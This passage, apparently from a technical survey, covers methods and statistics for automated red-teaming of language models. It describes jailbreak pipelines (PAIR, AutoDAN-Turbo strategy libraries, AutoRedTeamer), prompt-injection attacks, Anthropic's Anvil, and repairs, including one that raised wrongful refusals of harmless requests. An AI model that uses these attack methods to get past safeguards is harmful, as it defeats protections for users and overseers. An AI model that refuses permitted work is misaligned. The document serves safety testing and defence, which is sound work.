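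A bootstrap can put an interval around the whole curve. The tester draws 40 behaviours at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the curve. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the values at each budget forms the interval. He et al. used 2,000 draws. They note that the interval covers only the choice of behaviours, not variation between runs or disagreement among judges. Ehghaghi et al. also repeated every configuration with ten random seeds, which captures some of the variation between runs.

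When two pipelines attack the same behaviours, the tester should compare them behaviour by behaviour. Suppose the old pipeline succeeds on 8 of 40 behaviours and the new one on 14. If both succeed on the same 7, the new pipeline alone succeeds on another 7 and the old one alone on 1. If the pipelines were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so the 15-point lead is promising but uncertain. The tester can only do this calculation if the results for each behaviour were saved.

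### What a search that finds nothing can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a test without a single failure should reassure anyone. If each trial has a probability p of producing a failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

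Suppose the shop sends 300 independent test messages and gets no false promise. The bound is then 0.99%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a test of this size would produce no false promises less than 5% of the time. The rate could still be 0.5%, or five false promises per thousand such messages. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 messages with no false promise, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000.

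The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.2%. Similar messages weaken the result too. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages in each group and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. If the shop wrote its 300 messages from 30 templates, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1, they count as about 158 independent messages, and the bound is roughly 1.9%. These bounds apply to real customers only if the test messages resemble theirs.

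Attempts in an adaptive search are not independent, because each depends on the replies to earlier ones. An attacker stuck on one bad idea may send 300 versions of it. Kaur therefore counts a whole search as one trial, however many messages it contains. If the shop used its 300 queries for five separate searches of 60 on the same behaviour, it has five trials. The upper bound is then 45%, and it limits the chance that another such search would succeed, not the failure rate per message. The five trials are independent only if each search starts afresh and shares no memory with the others.

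A failed search can still be strong evidence if the pipeline is good at telling flawed assistants from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a search reports a failure 90% of the time on a system with elevated risk and 10% of the time on one with acceptable risk. An empty search then divides the odds of elevated risk by nine:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

A fixed test distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. But if the search also reports a failure on 85% of acceptable systems, an empty result cuts the odds that the system is unacceptable by only a third. A high ASR alone therefore does not make a pipeline's empty results informative.

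The shop can estimate the first of these rates with a positive control, a copy of the assistant with a known flaw. It might add a loophole to the copy's refund instructions and run the pipeline on it ten times. If nine searches find the loophole, an empty search on the real assistant is useful evidence that it has no similar flaw, but if only two do, the evidence is very weak. The planted flaw should be about as hard to find as the flaws the shop is worried about, since an obvious one would make the pipeline look better than it is. The second rate is harder to estimate because the shop needs an assistant known to be acceptable.

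### What a report must state

Published results often leave out even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one yes/no harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. The unit of counting also matters. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 listed harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times, so a reader cannot work out the share of harmful replies.

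Nguyen and colleagues and Kaur both list what a reader needs to check a result. Together with the conditions for comparing ASRs, their lists suggest that a report on a multi-step pipeline should state:

- the behaviours, how the tester chose them, and whether the attacker was tuned on any of them
- what counts as a failure, including any score threshold, and whether percentages refer to behaviours, replies or whole searches
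- the target's exact version and settings, including its instructions, temperature, tools and filters
- the attacker and critic models, their instructions, and what the attacker could see and change
- the number of chains or branches, rounds and turns, the stopping rule, and which replies the judge scored
- the judge's version and instructions, its error rates against human labels for each target and method, and whether it also guided the search
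- the budget limit and the average use of target queries, other model calls, tokens and time, with failed searches included and development costs listed separately
- the ASR at several budgets, with raw counts, intervals and the number of complete reruns
- the ASR for unmodified requests, sent once and as many times as the pipeline was allowed to query the target
- the number of distinct failures after merging duplicates
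- for searches that found nothing, how many were independent, why each one ended, and how often the pipeline found a known flaw

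## Iterative refinement against retrieval and chain of thought

A tester can help the attacker model write a better attempt in three ways. Refinement gives it criticism of its last attempt. Retrieval-augmented generation gives it examples or strategies from earlier tests. Chain-of-thought prompting has it reason in writing before it attacks. Published comparisons often treat these methods as alternatives, but a single pipeline can use all three, so it is more useful to measure how much each adds with the same resources.

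### What each one gives the attacker

Suppose the shop's assistant has just answered the kettle message by offering to open a refund request, and the attacker is about to write its second attempt.

| Approach | What the attacker can use | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | The assistant's reply, and the criticism that the customer asked for a decision | Experience from other tests |
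| Retrieval | A stored note from a test about delivery dates, where questions about timing drew out promises | Evidence that the note applies to refunds |
| Chain of thought | Its own reasoning that a question about timing may not lead the assistant to apply its policy | Any new evidence about the assistant |

The last row follows from how the attacker produces its reasoning. If q is the behaviour, hₖ the record of the search so far and m the retrieved material, then

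r ~ A(· | q, hₖ, m),  xₖ₊₁ ~ A(· | q, hₖ, m, r)

The attacker A writes the reasoning r before the attempt xₖ₊₁. It produces r from material it already has, so r cannot contain a new observation of the target. Reasoning can still help, because writing it out may lead the attacker to a conclusion it would otherwise have missed.

Retrieval, chain of thought and iterative refinement work well together in the refund search. The stored note provides the idea of asking about timing, the reasoning adapts it from deliveries to refunds, and the assistant's next reply shows whether it worked. If the assistant answers that timing depends on approval, the critic can explain why the note did not apply to refunds. Winninger's program, described earlier, combines all three in this way.

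### AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library

PAIR starts each behaviour from nothing, even if it has just solved a similar one. To keep that experience, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, built a library of strategies. They define a strategy as any added text that raises the judge's score. The method has five steps:

1. The attacker works on 50 warm-up requests without any strategies. The program logs every attempt, reply and score.
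2. The program draws two logged attempts at random. If one scored higher, another model describes what changed and gives the strategy a name, a definition and an example.
3. The program files the strategy under the lower-scoring reply, which it converts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.
4. In a later search, the program compares the target's latest reply with the stored ones. From the closest matches, it picks the strategies that brought the largest gains in score.
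5. The attacker uses a strategy that gained more than five points on its own, or combines several that gained two to five. If the best gain was below two, the program tells the attacker to avoid those strategies and find a new one.

This form of retrieval depends on refinement because the lookup requires a reply from the target. The first attempt in each search therefore uses no stored strategy.

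After the warm-up, the program worked through 400 HarmBench behaviours five times, adding strategies to its library. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and tested it on the same 400 behaviours. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, the average ASR was 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for TAP and 22.8% for PAIR. Reusing the behaviours could have inflated the result, but the ASR fell by less than 4% on requests from other collections.

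How well a strategy library works depends heavily on the attacker model that uses it. Liu and colleagues took a library of 21 strategies, learned in attacks on Llama 2 7B, and used it unchanged against Llama 3 70B. The ASR was 41.3% with Llama 2 7B as the attacker and 58.8% with Llama 3 70B. Letting the library grow during the new attacks raised the 58.8% to only 60.5%. A tester with a weak attacker would probably gain more from switching to a stronger one than from collecting more strategies.

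A strategy library is also useful only if earlier attempts made some progress. On Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 3.0% and 1.6%, slightly below PAIR's 4.8% and 2.8%. If almost every attempt gets the same refusal, the method has few score differences from which to extract a strategy.

### AutoRedTeamer's memory of attacks

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, store whole attack methods instead of short strategies. One agent reads research papers and turns the attacks they describe into code. A second agent chooses which attacks to apply to each behaviour, with the help of a memory in three parts:

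- earlier behaviours and the attacks used on them
- the success rate, cost and number of uses of each attack, along with the results of combinations
- the attacks already tried on the current behaviour

The program searches its memory for similar behaviours, not similar replies, so the memory can guide the first attempt too. PAIR is one of the stored attacks, so a lookup can lead to a refinement loop.

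The published comparison counts all model calls, not only queries to the target:

| Method | Calls to prepare | Llama 3.1 70B: ASR, calls | GPT-4o: ASR, calls | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: ASR, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0 | 60%, 26 | 53%, 27 | 4%, 25 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 60,000 | 67%, 8 | 76%, 6 | 2%, 258 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82 | 82%, 14 | 69%, 16 | 28%, 12 |

AutoDAN-Turbo uses 18 fewer calls per behaviour than PAIR on Llama, so it would take about 3,300 behaviours to make up for the 60,000 calls used to build its library. By the same calculation, AutoRedTeamer would make up for its 82 preparatory calls after seven behaviours, but that count excludes the work of the people who invented the attacks it stores, including one invented by an expert. The L2C study, which counted tokens, found that preparation took much more compute.

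To measure the value of the memory, Zhou and colleagues removed it and ran the system on GPT-4o again:

| How the agent chose attacks | ASR | Calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the memory | 69% | 16 | 19,000 |
| Without the memory | 43% | 24 | 26,000 |
| At random | 12% | 20 | 23,000 |

This is strong evidence that retrieval helps, because the target and the stored attacks stayed the same. With 240 behaviours, a gap of 26 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The memory also saved tokens overall, presumably because searches succeeded sooner. The gap between 12% and 43% shows that a language model can choose sensibly among attacks even without records of earlier results.

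However, the memory was built up during the test, so attacks on later behaviours benefited from results on earlier ones in the same collection. The experiment does not show how well the memory would work on a different kind of behaviour. Without the memory, AutoRedTeamer also did worse than PAIR alone, although PAIR used GPT-4o as its attacker and AutoRedTeamer used the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B.

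### Learning which stored texts to use

The selector by Zymet and colleagues, introduced in the first section, learns to choose from a store of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that other researchers had collected. One request and two tactics can form more than eight trillion instructions for the attacker, far too many to try them all.

In each trial, the program draws 500 combinations at random. A small neural network with about 2,200 weights predicts how likely each one is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The program samples a score for each combination from this prediction and picks the one with the highest score, so it sometimes picks an uncertain combination over one with a better record. The attacker writes an attempt from the chosen texts, and the judge's verdict updates the network. The program cannot choose a combination again after it has succeeded.

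The researchers ran 10,000 trials per target with two versions of the selector, one that explored widely and one that favoured combinations similar to past successes:

| Target | Random choice | Exploring selector | Aggressive selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Part of the aggressive selector's gain came from choosing easier requests. Its 4,500 successes on Llama 3 70B covered only 1,052 different requests, while random selection's 876 successes covered 864. A team that has to test 40 specified behaviours can't improve its results by replacing the difficult ones.

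A second experiment avoided this problem. The program was assigned 400 HarmBench behaviours it had not seen in training and could choose only the tactic. With up to 150 attempts per behaviour, it succeeded on 93.4% of them against Llama 3 70B. Zymet and colleagues compare this with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 21.5% for PAIR, but they took those figures from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper, which used different attackers. They also give no result for randomly chosen tactics. If each random attempt had an independent 8.8% chance of success, at least one of 150 would almost always succeed. Real behaviours differ in difficulty, but the example shows why we cannot infer from the 93.4% how much the program's choice of tactics helped.

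The selector's training transferred unevenly to other targets. After training on Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version reached 55.5% on Mistral 7B, almost the same as when it had trained on Mistral itself. After training on Mistral, it reached 25.4% on Llama, well above random choice but far below the 45.0% it achieved after training on Llama.

### Looking up advice during a conversation

A single lookup may not be enough if the target's replies move the conversation in an unexpected direction. *REDCODER* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an attacker that has up to five turns of conversation to get a coding assistant to write code with a security flaw. A commercial code scanner acts as the judge.

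To build the library, the researchers ran many practice conversations about the same tasks. When a failed conversation preceded a successful one, a language model compared the two and summarised the change that had led to success. The program stored this summary under each exchange in the successful conversation. During a test, it compares the latest exchange with the stored ones and gives the attacker the summary for the closest match.

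Mo and colleagues compared four versions on two coding models:

| Version | Source of the summaries | When the attacker gets one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | None | Never | Lowest |
| One lookup | Failed and successful conversations | Once, after the first turn | Better than no retrieval |
| Successes only | Successful conversations | At every turn after the first | Better than no retrieval |
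| Full version | Failed and successful conversations | At every turn after the first | Best |

Using failures probably works better because a successful conversation contains many features unrelated to its success, and comparing it with a failure on the same task helps to isolate the ones that mattered. AutoDAN-Turbo also extracts its strategies from pairs of attempts with different scores.

The attacker in the version without retrieval had already been trained on 2,098 successful practice conversations, so the experiment measures what retrieval adds to an attacker that has learned from much the same experience. An untrained attacker might benefit more, or it might be worse at following the retrieved advice.

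The practice stage and the final test also shared 43 of the 170 coding tasks. Mo and colleagues argue that this does not invalidate the result because the practice target was a different model. But a summary from one of the shared tasks could contain advice that fits that task unusually well. Reporting the other 127 tasks separately would show whether the advantage holds on new tasks.

### What happened without PAIR's written reasoning

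Chao and colleagues tested two changes to PAIR, with Mixtral as the attacker and Vicuna as the target. In one run, they removed the instruction to assess each failed attempt in writing, but still gave the attacker the earlier attempts, replies and verdicts. In another, they kept the assessment and removed the example attempts from the instructions.

| Attacker's instructions | ASR | Queries per success |
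|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93% | 13.0 |
| Without the written assessment | 87% | 14.7 |
| Without the examples | 76% | 14.0 |

The researchers conclude that the reasoning improved the search, but the evidence is weak. With 100 behaviours per run, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference is about −2 to 14 points. The same attacker and target scored 88% in the paper's main results, five points below the 93% here, so two runs with the complete instructions may differ almost as much as the runs with and without reasoning.

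The examples had a clearer effect, with an interval of roughly 7 to 27 points. They are a simple form of stored experience, although the attacker gets the same ones for every behaviour rather than retrieving them. This experiment therefore supports giving the attacker good examples more than having it reason in writing.

Reasoning is hard to separate from refinement. In PAIR, the attacker's written assessment is both its chain of thought and its criticism of the last attempt, so removing the assessment takes away some of each. Vicuna was also an easy target, which left little room for reasoning to improve the result. Working out why an attempt failed could matter more on a harder target.

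The target's reasoning gives the attacker new evidence, and it helped the critic in tests by Kang and colleagues.

### Reasoning models that refuse to attack

Some current models are trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. This might help them plan an attack, but it might also lead them to recognise the task as harmful and refuse it.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) used the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B to attack GPT-4.1. Its attack success rate (ASR) was near zero at first, which the paper links to strong refusals in reasoning models. After reinforcement learning, it reached 71% to 79% with single-turn attacks. The model was therefore capable of attacking well, but its original training had not prepared it to. Refusals were not the only obstacle, because models with their safety training removed also attacked poorly.

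These results do not show that the reasoning caused the refusals. Showing that would require testing the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. A model's safety training could make it refuse with or without reasoning, and some models without this kind of reasoning refuse too. In the PAIR experiments, GPT-3.5 had an ASR of 69% as the attacker, compared with 78% for the much smaller Vicuna. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse partly because of its safety training and partly because it had trouble with the required output format.

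Refusal rates also vary between model families. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained each model to play both attacker and defender. Llama 3.1 8B refused the attacker's role 25.3% of the time, compared with less than 0.11% for three Qwen models. The paper suggests that Llama's safety training affected its attacks because both roles shared the same weights. A version of Llama modified to refuse less still refused 7.2% of the time.

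In DialTree, by contrast, the attacker refused less often after training on examples that included a chain of thought. The examples may have helped for reasons other than the chain of thought, but the result shows that an attacker can write out its reasoning and still carry out its task.

An attacker model's refusals use up its call budget, so if it refuses a quarter of 60 calls, it makes only 45 attempts. Comparing it with an attacker that refuses less often will then partly measure the difference in refusal rates. Before choosing a reasoning model as the attacker, the tester should run it on a few behaviours with reasoning on and off, and count both its refusals and its confirmed successes.

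### Why the published comparisons can't settle the question

Comparing AutoDAN-Turbo with PAIR does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because AutoDAN-Turbo adds a library, a model that summarises strategies and a long preparation stage, and it also refines its attempts. Which method does better also depends on the budget. In the L2C study, AutoDAN-Turbo had the higher ASR on Llama 3.1 70B but used two-thirds more tokens. When He and colleagues limited target queries, PAIR was slightly ahead at five and ten queries and AutoDAN-Turbo at 100.

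The evidence for refinement has similar gaps. Feffer and colleagues' unrefined attempts failed against recent open-weight models, but about 17% succeeded after refinement with PAIR. This suggests that refinement is important on such targets, but PAIR also allowed more attempts, and the researchers were not testing the difference between refined and unrefined attempts.

A better comparison changes one part and keeps the rest. In one test, Wallace and colleagues changed only the attacker model, running both GPT-Red and an unmodified GPT-5.5 in the same set-up. The attacker works through ten tasks in sequence, carries lessons from one attempt to the next and chooses which task to attack next. Running either attacker again without the carried lessons would show how much those lessons contribute.

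### A test with all eight combinations

Refinement, retrieval and chain of thought can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are invented to show how a tester would read the results, and each assumes 100 behaviours.

| Refinement | Retrieval | Chain of thought | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 10% |
| No | No | Yes | 12% |
| No | Yes | No | 24% |
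| No | Yes | Yes | 27% |
| Yes | No | No | 22% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 27% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 29% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |

The average effect of refinement comes from four pairs of rows that differ only in refinement:

[(22 − 10) + (27 − 12) + (29 − 24) + (33 − 27)] / 4 = 9.5 points

The same calculation gives 10.5 points for retrieval and 3.5 for chain of thought. The gains from retrieval and refinement overlap. Retrieval adds an average of 14.5 points without refinement but only 6.5 with it, perhaps because the stored notes often contain what the attacker could have learned from the target's replies. Comparing only the first and last rows would show a gain of 23 points but not how much each module contributed.

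For the results to mean this, the tester has to keep the conditions alike:

- **Budget.** Every search gets the same limit on total tokens, including those of the critic and the lookup. A pipeline without refinement spends the savings on more fresh attempts. The tester also records target queries.
- **Refinement.** When it is off, the attacker sees nothing from earlier attempts. When it is on, the same critic writes the criticism in all four conditions, so that switching off the attacker's reasoning does not remove the criticism too.
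- **Retrieval.** The program looks up material by behaviour, since the attacker in half of the conditions never receives a reply. The library comes from other behaviours and stays frozen during the test. The tester reports the cost of building it separately.
- **Models and judge.** The attacker, target and judge stay the same, and a second judge confirms each success before the search stops. The attacker must be able to work with its reasoning on or off.

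A ninth condition with notes drawn at random from the library would show whether finding the right note matters or whether any examples would help.

The test needs many searches to detect small effects. With 100 behaviours in each of the eight conditions, the 95% margin of error on an average effect is about six points if all searches are independent. The invented gains from refinement and retrieval exceed that margin, but the 3.5-point gain from chain of thought does not. Reducing the margin to three points would take nearly 400 searches per condition, or about four runs of each behaviour. The difference between 14.5 and 6.5 points is also uncertain with 100 searches per condition, because its margin is about 12 points. Comparing the conditions behaviour by behaviour would usually narrow these margins.

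### Which method to use when

None of the experiments above ran all eight combinations at one budget, so the advice that follows is inference from partial evidence.

On a new target, a tester should start with refinement, because no library of experience with that target exists yet. Including a few good examples in the attacker's instructions would probably help too. An existing library from another target is also worth trying, since the results from AutoDAN-Turbo and Zymet and colleagues suggest that some of its contents will carry over. If the borrowed library brings no improvement on a small set of behaviours, the tester can remove it.

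Retrieval is most useful in repeated tests, where the work of building the library benefits many runs. If the shop tests a new version of its assistant every month, it can keep one frozen library for comparing versions and a second that grows as the attacker finds new failures. Over time, the second will fill with attacks on weaknesses that the shop has already fixed, so each entry should record when it last worked. Some searches should also run without the library, because stored successes direct the attacker towards known weaknesses.

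With a small budget, the choice depends on whether target queries or tokens are scarce. If the shop can send only ten messages to the target, the attacker should consult an existing library and reason before each one, since neither step uses a target query. If tokens are scarce, the shop should cut long chains of thought first, because there is little evidence that they help. A short retrieved note uses far fewer tokens, and in AutoRedTeamer's test the memory reduced total token use. But building a new library for one small test would probably use more tokens than it saved, and the shop would do better to use those tokens for more attempts.

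## Using a pipeline before release and acting on its findings

Outsiders may spend weeks or months attacking a model's safeguards after release, while the developer has only hours or days to test them beforehand, according to 智东西's summary of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic built Anvil, the automated red-teaming system that the first section compared with bounty hunters, to look for flaws in that shorter time. Its November 2026 report on Anvil is probably the fullest account so far of a developer attacking its own products this way.

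### Anvil in outline

Anvil starts many Claude sessions in parallel. Each session attacks a target model together with the classifiers that guard it, and adapts its requests to the target's replies. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, but Claude plans most of the search during the session. By contrast, the Haize Labs stack fixed the order of its calls in advance, and AgenticRed evolved a program to set the order.

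The results depend heavily on the attacker model. Anthropic found that Anvil usually had a higher success rate when it ran on a stronger Claude model. To compare two releases, a developer should test both with the same attacker model. It should then run its strongest attacker separately to look for flaws.

Anthropic also ran Anvil and its best earlier system on 124 cybersecurity tasks with similar budgets. Anvil got the target to complete 118 of them, and the older system got it to complete 75. The older system could already return a conversation to an earlier point, but it had no tools for checking the classifiers' scores or exploring complex strategies. An outsider normally learns only whether a classifier blocked a request, so part of Anvil's lead may come from scores that real attackers can't see.

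### How Anvil compared with people

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: 24 pairings of question and classifier | Tied with Anvil on 1 | More severe finding on 23 |
| Cybersecurity: 24 pairings of task and target | 2 successes in 22 pairings tried | 24 successes |
| Hidden reasoning: requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

In biology, Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find a *jailbreak* (an input that gets past a model's safeguards) that elicited substantially harmful information. It also found three universal jailbreaks, templates that work on many questions with small changes, and these were more severe than the two best from the latest bounty round. Human testers have found such templates hard to produce. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red teaming in which no attack drew answers to all eight target questions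 in as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

The cybersecurity result depends on the definition of success. The outside experts reported 11 successes, but in nine of them a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, had written or run the attack code. Anthropic counts a success only if the guarded target carries out every step, which leaves two. This is a sensible rule for testing the target's safeguards, but criminals would not limit themselves to one model, so the nine rejected cases still deserve attention.

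The gap between 435 and 102,200 requests is the most striking figure but the least certain, because each side has only one first success and its timing depends heavily on luck. The experts needed more than 27 hours to find their first leak. If those hours cover the same search as the 102,200 requests, they sent about one request per second and were probably using scripts. Counting requests makes them look less efficient than counting hours would. The leaks Anvil found on at least 38 of 76 tasks within 102,200 requests are better evidence of its lead. The worst leaks each side found were about equally severe.

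Human testers still used strategies that Anvil did not. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the testers' and Anvil's biology attacks into 54 types. Both used 30 of the types, the testers alone used 18, and Anvil alone used six. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared types. The types that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only the testers used.

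The human-only strategies were therefore mostly weaker against these classifiers, but some could work better against the next version. The counts are approximate because they come from samples and because Claude did both the sorting and Anvil's attacks. A developer could give the attacker the 18 types as starting strategies and keep paying people to look for others.

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of matching or beating, by January 2027, its bounty hunters' collective findings on biological and chemical weapons. It declared the goal complete on October 6, after comparing Anvil with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic built the system, chose the comparison, judged the result and had an interest in the outcome, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

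### Confirming findings and grouping duplicates

Repair starts with checking which apparent successes are real. Suppose the shop's pipeline flags 60 attempts just before the launch of a new assistant. A panel of judges, like the one in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, first removes the likely false alarms. An employee then reads the remaining replies. In specialised fields, this reader has to be an expert. Oathout and colleagues recommend that cybersecurity experts judge whether what a coding agent has built is dangerous.

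Suppose 45 attempts survive. In 38 of them, the customer asks when the money will arrive. In the other seven, the customer mentions an approval that an employee supposedly gave by phone. The 45 successful attacks exploit only two flaws. If the shop repairs only the first, the number of successful attacks falls by 84%, but the second flaw remains. To check whether two attacks are duplicates, the shop can repair the flaw behind one and see whether the other still works.

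*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites evidence that attack success r ​​rates (ASR) can hide differences in the number of unique vulnerabilities found. In tests it cites of the red-teaming system ASPIRE, a search that kept exploiting successful ideas had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while a search that kept exploring had an ASR of 40.0% and found 81. Defences also ranked differently on the two measures. The filter PI-Guard lowered the ASR more than MELON and one other defence did, but it removed only 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%.

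AutoPI writes an attempt for each of 132 kinds of prompt injection, then refines the failures using a judge's feedback. Its results include both the attack success rate and coverage, the share of techniques with at least one success. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered more than 90% of the 34 techniques in its list, and no other attacker exceeded 65%. AutoPI has an advantage here because it searches the same list that defines coverage. Developers can still apply the idea to their own lists to see which kinds of attack a test never tried.

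The developer also has to decide which flaws to fix first. Anthropic has proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because some unlock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful output. The shop should delay its launch to fix a flaw that lets a customer trigger a payment, but it can launch before fixing one that produces an oddly worded apology. It should set these rules before the test, while nobody knows which ones would be inconvenient to follow.

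### Repairs and their side effects

The shop could add a sentence about timing questions to the assistant's instructions. A better fix would be a program that lets the assistant state a payment date only if the shop's records contain an employee's approval. This would stop both kinds of attack because it doesn't depend on how the customer words the request.

Fixing a flaw often requires developers to change a classifier or the model's training, and this can open a new gap. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case at Anthropic in which training a model to recognise instructions planted in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. A test limited to the original flaw would have missed this.

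Repairs can also make a model refuse too much. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had an AI agent repair a version of Gemma 4 12B that had lost most of its refusals. Over 12 hours, the agent generated training examples and tested its candidate repairs repeatedly on 338 questions. A candidate was ineligible if it refused harmless requests more than five percentage points more often than the starting model. Once the agent had chosen its best candidate, Skye and Eam tested it on 337 other questions, with three judgements for each:

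| Version | Harmful help | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | 26 of 663 | 8 of 348 |
| Before the repair | 470 of 663 | 0 of 348 |
| After the repair | 1 of 663 | 25 of 348 |

Harmful help almost disappeared, but wrongful refusals rose to 7.2%, exceeding the five-point limit. The problem showed up only because Skye and Eam had withheld some questions from the agent. The shop should likewise test each repair on ordinary refund questions that it did not use while writing it.

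Automated repair may soon be practical for well-understood failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents' best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, but for a newly discovered flaw, someone first has to turn the finding into a set of test items.

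### Replaying old attacks, then attacking again

After a repair, the tester replays each saved attack several times. An attack that worked in 30% of tries before the repair would still fail five times in a row 17% of the time if the repair had done nothing. The probability of nine failures in a row would be 4%.

Replay takes little effort and catches old flaws that return in a later version, but it is a poor measure of how well a system resists an attacker who adapts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise them over up to 64 attempts, the rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The agents' ranking also changed. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate on the original injections, 0.49%, but its rate after adaptation was 65.23%, more than twice Sonnet 5's. Some of the increase comes from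 the extra attempts alone, but a real attacker can make those too.

Anthropic used both kinds of test, and a third based on real use, while improving the classifiers that stop its models from revealing hidden reasoning:

| Measure | Target | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: saved attacks that the classifier missed | Not broken down by model | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive: requests before half of Anvil's sessions produced a substantial leak | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
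| | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic: success rate of attempts to extract reasoning | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The fixed measure improved almost 80-fold, but the cost of an adaptive attack only tripled or a little more. A team that relied on replay alone could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

The adaptive measure counts requests because Anvil eventually succeeds in many sessions. When the ASR stays near 100%, it can't show that an attack has become harder, but the number of requests needed for each success can. In the cybersecurity tests, safeguards raised the number of messages needed per task by up to 28 times, although Anvil still got the guarded Opus 5 to complete the great majority of tasks.

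A full adaptive test of the reasoning classifiers took about a day. To shorten it, Anthropic saved 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. A test that started from these sessions took three hours and ranked the versions of the safeguards in the same order as the full test. The shorter test is useful while engineers are working on a classifier, but the saved sessions contain only known strategies, so the developer still needs an unrestricted search before release. If that search finds nothing, the limits on null results described earlier apply.

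Live traffic is the only one of the three measures that involves real attackers, and for a new model it exists only after release. The success rate in live traffic can also fall for reasons unrelated to the safeguards, for example if the most skilled attackers give up or switch to another company's model. Anthropic made other improvements in the same period, so it does not credit Anvil with the whole decline. It reports only that stronger results in Anvil's tests coincided with fewer successes in live traffic. Switching on a new classifier for a random half of accounts would give better evidence of cause, but it would temporarily leave the other half less protected.

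### More attacks, weaker training

A developer can also train the target on the successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that a team from three universities in Canada, China and Sweden tested whether training on more of these attacks is always better. The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained two copies of the model, one on each tool's successful attacks, and tested both with three attacks not used to train either copy.

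| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked test tasks after retraining, under the worst of the three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

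The test was small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about zero to 41 points. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the two tools differ in more than the variety of their attacks, so variety may not be the cause. Both models in the comparison had received training, so the result does not show that training on attacks is worse than doing nothing.

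Another study cited by Damianakis and Psounis comes closer to showing actual harm. The ASR on an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after attacks that clustered around two templates were added to a model's training data.

The researchers in Zorz's report also built an alternative, PIPETTE. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Against the trained agent, attackers that rewrote their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95% compared with 61.86%. PIPETTE changed both the attacks and the agent's training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more varied attacks.

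A developer could apply the same idea without a new tool by limiting how many examples each technique contributes to the training data. It should also leave a few entire techniques out of that data and use them to test the retrained model. If it leaves out only individual attacks, the test will include rewordings of the training examples.

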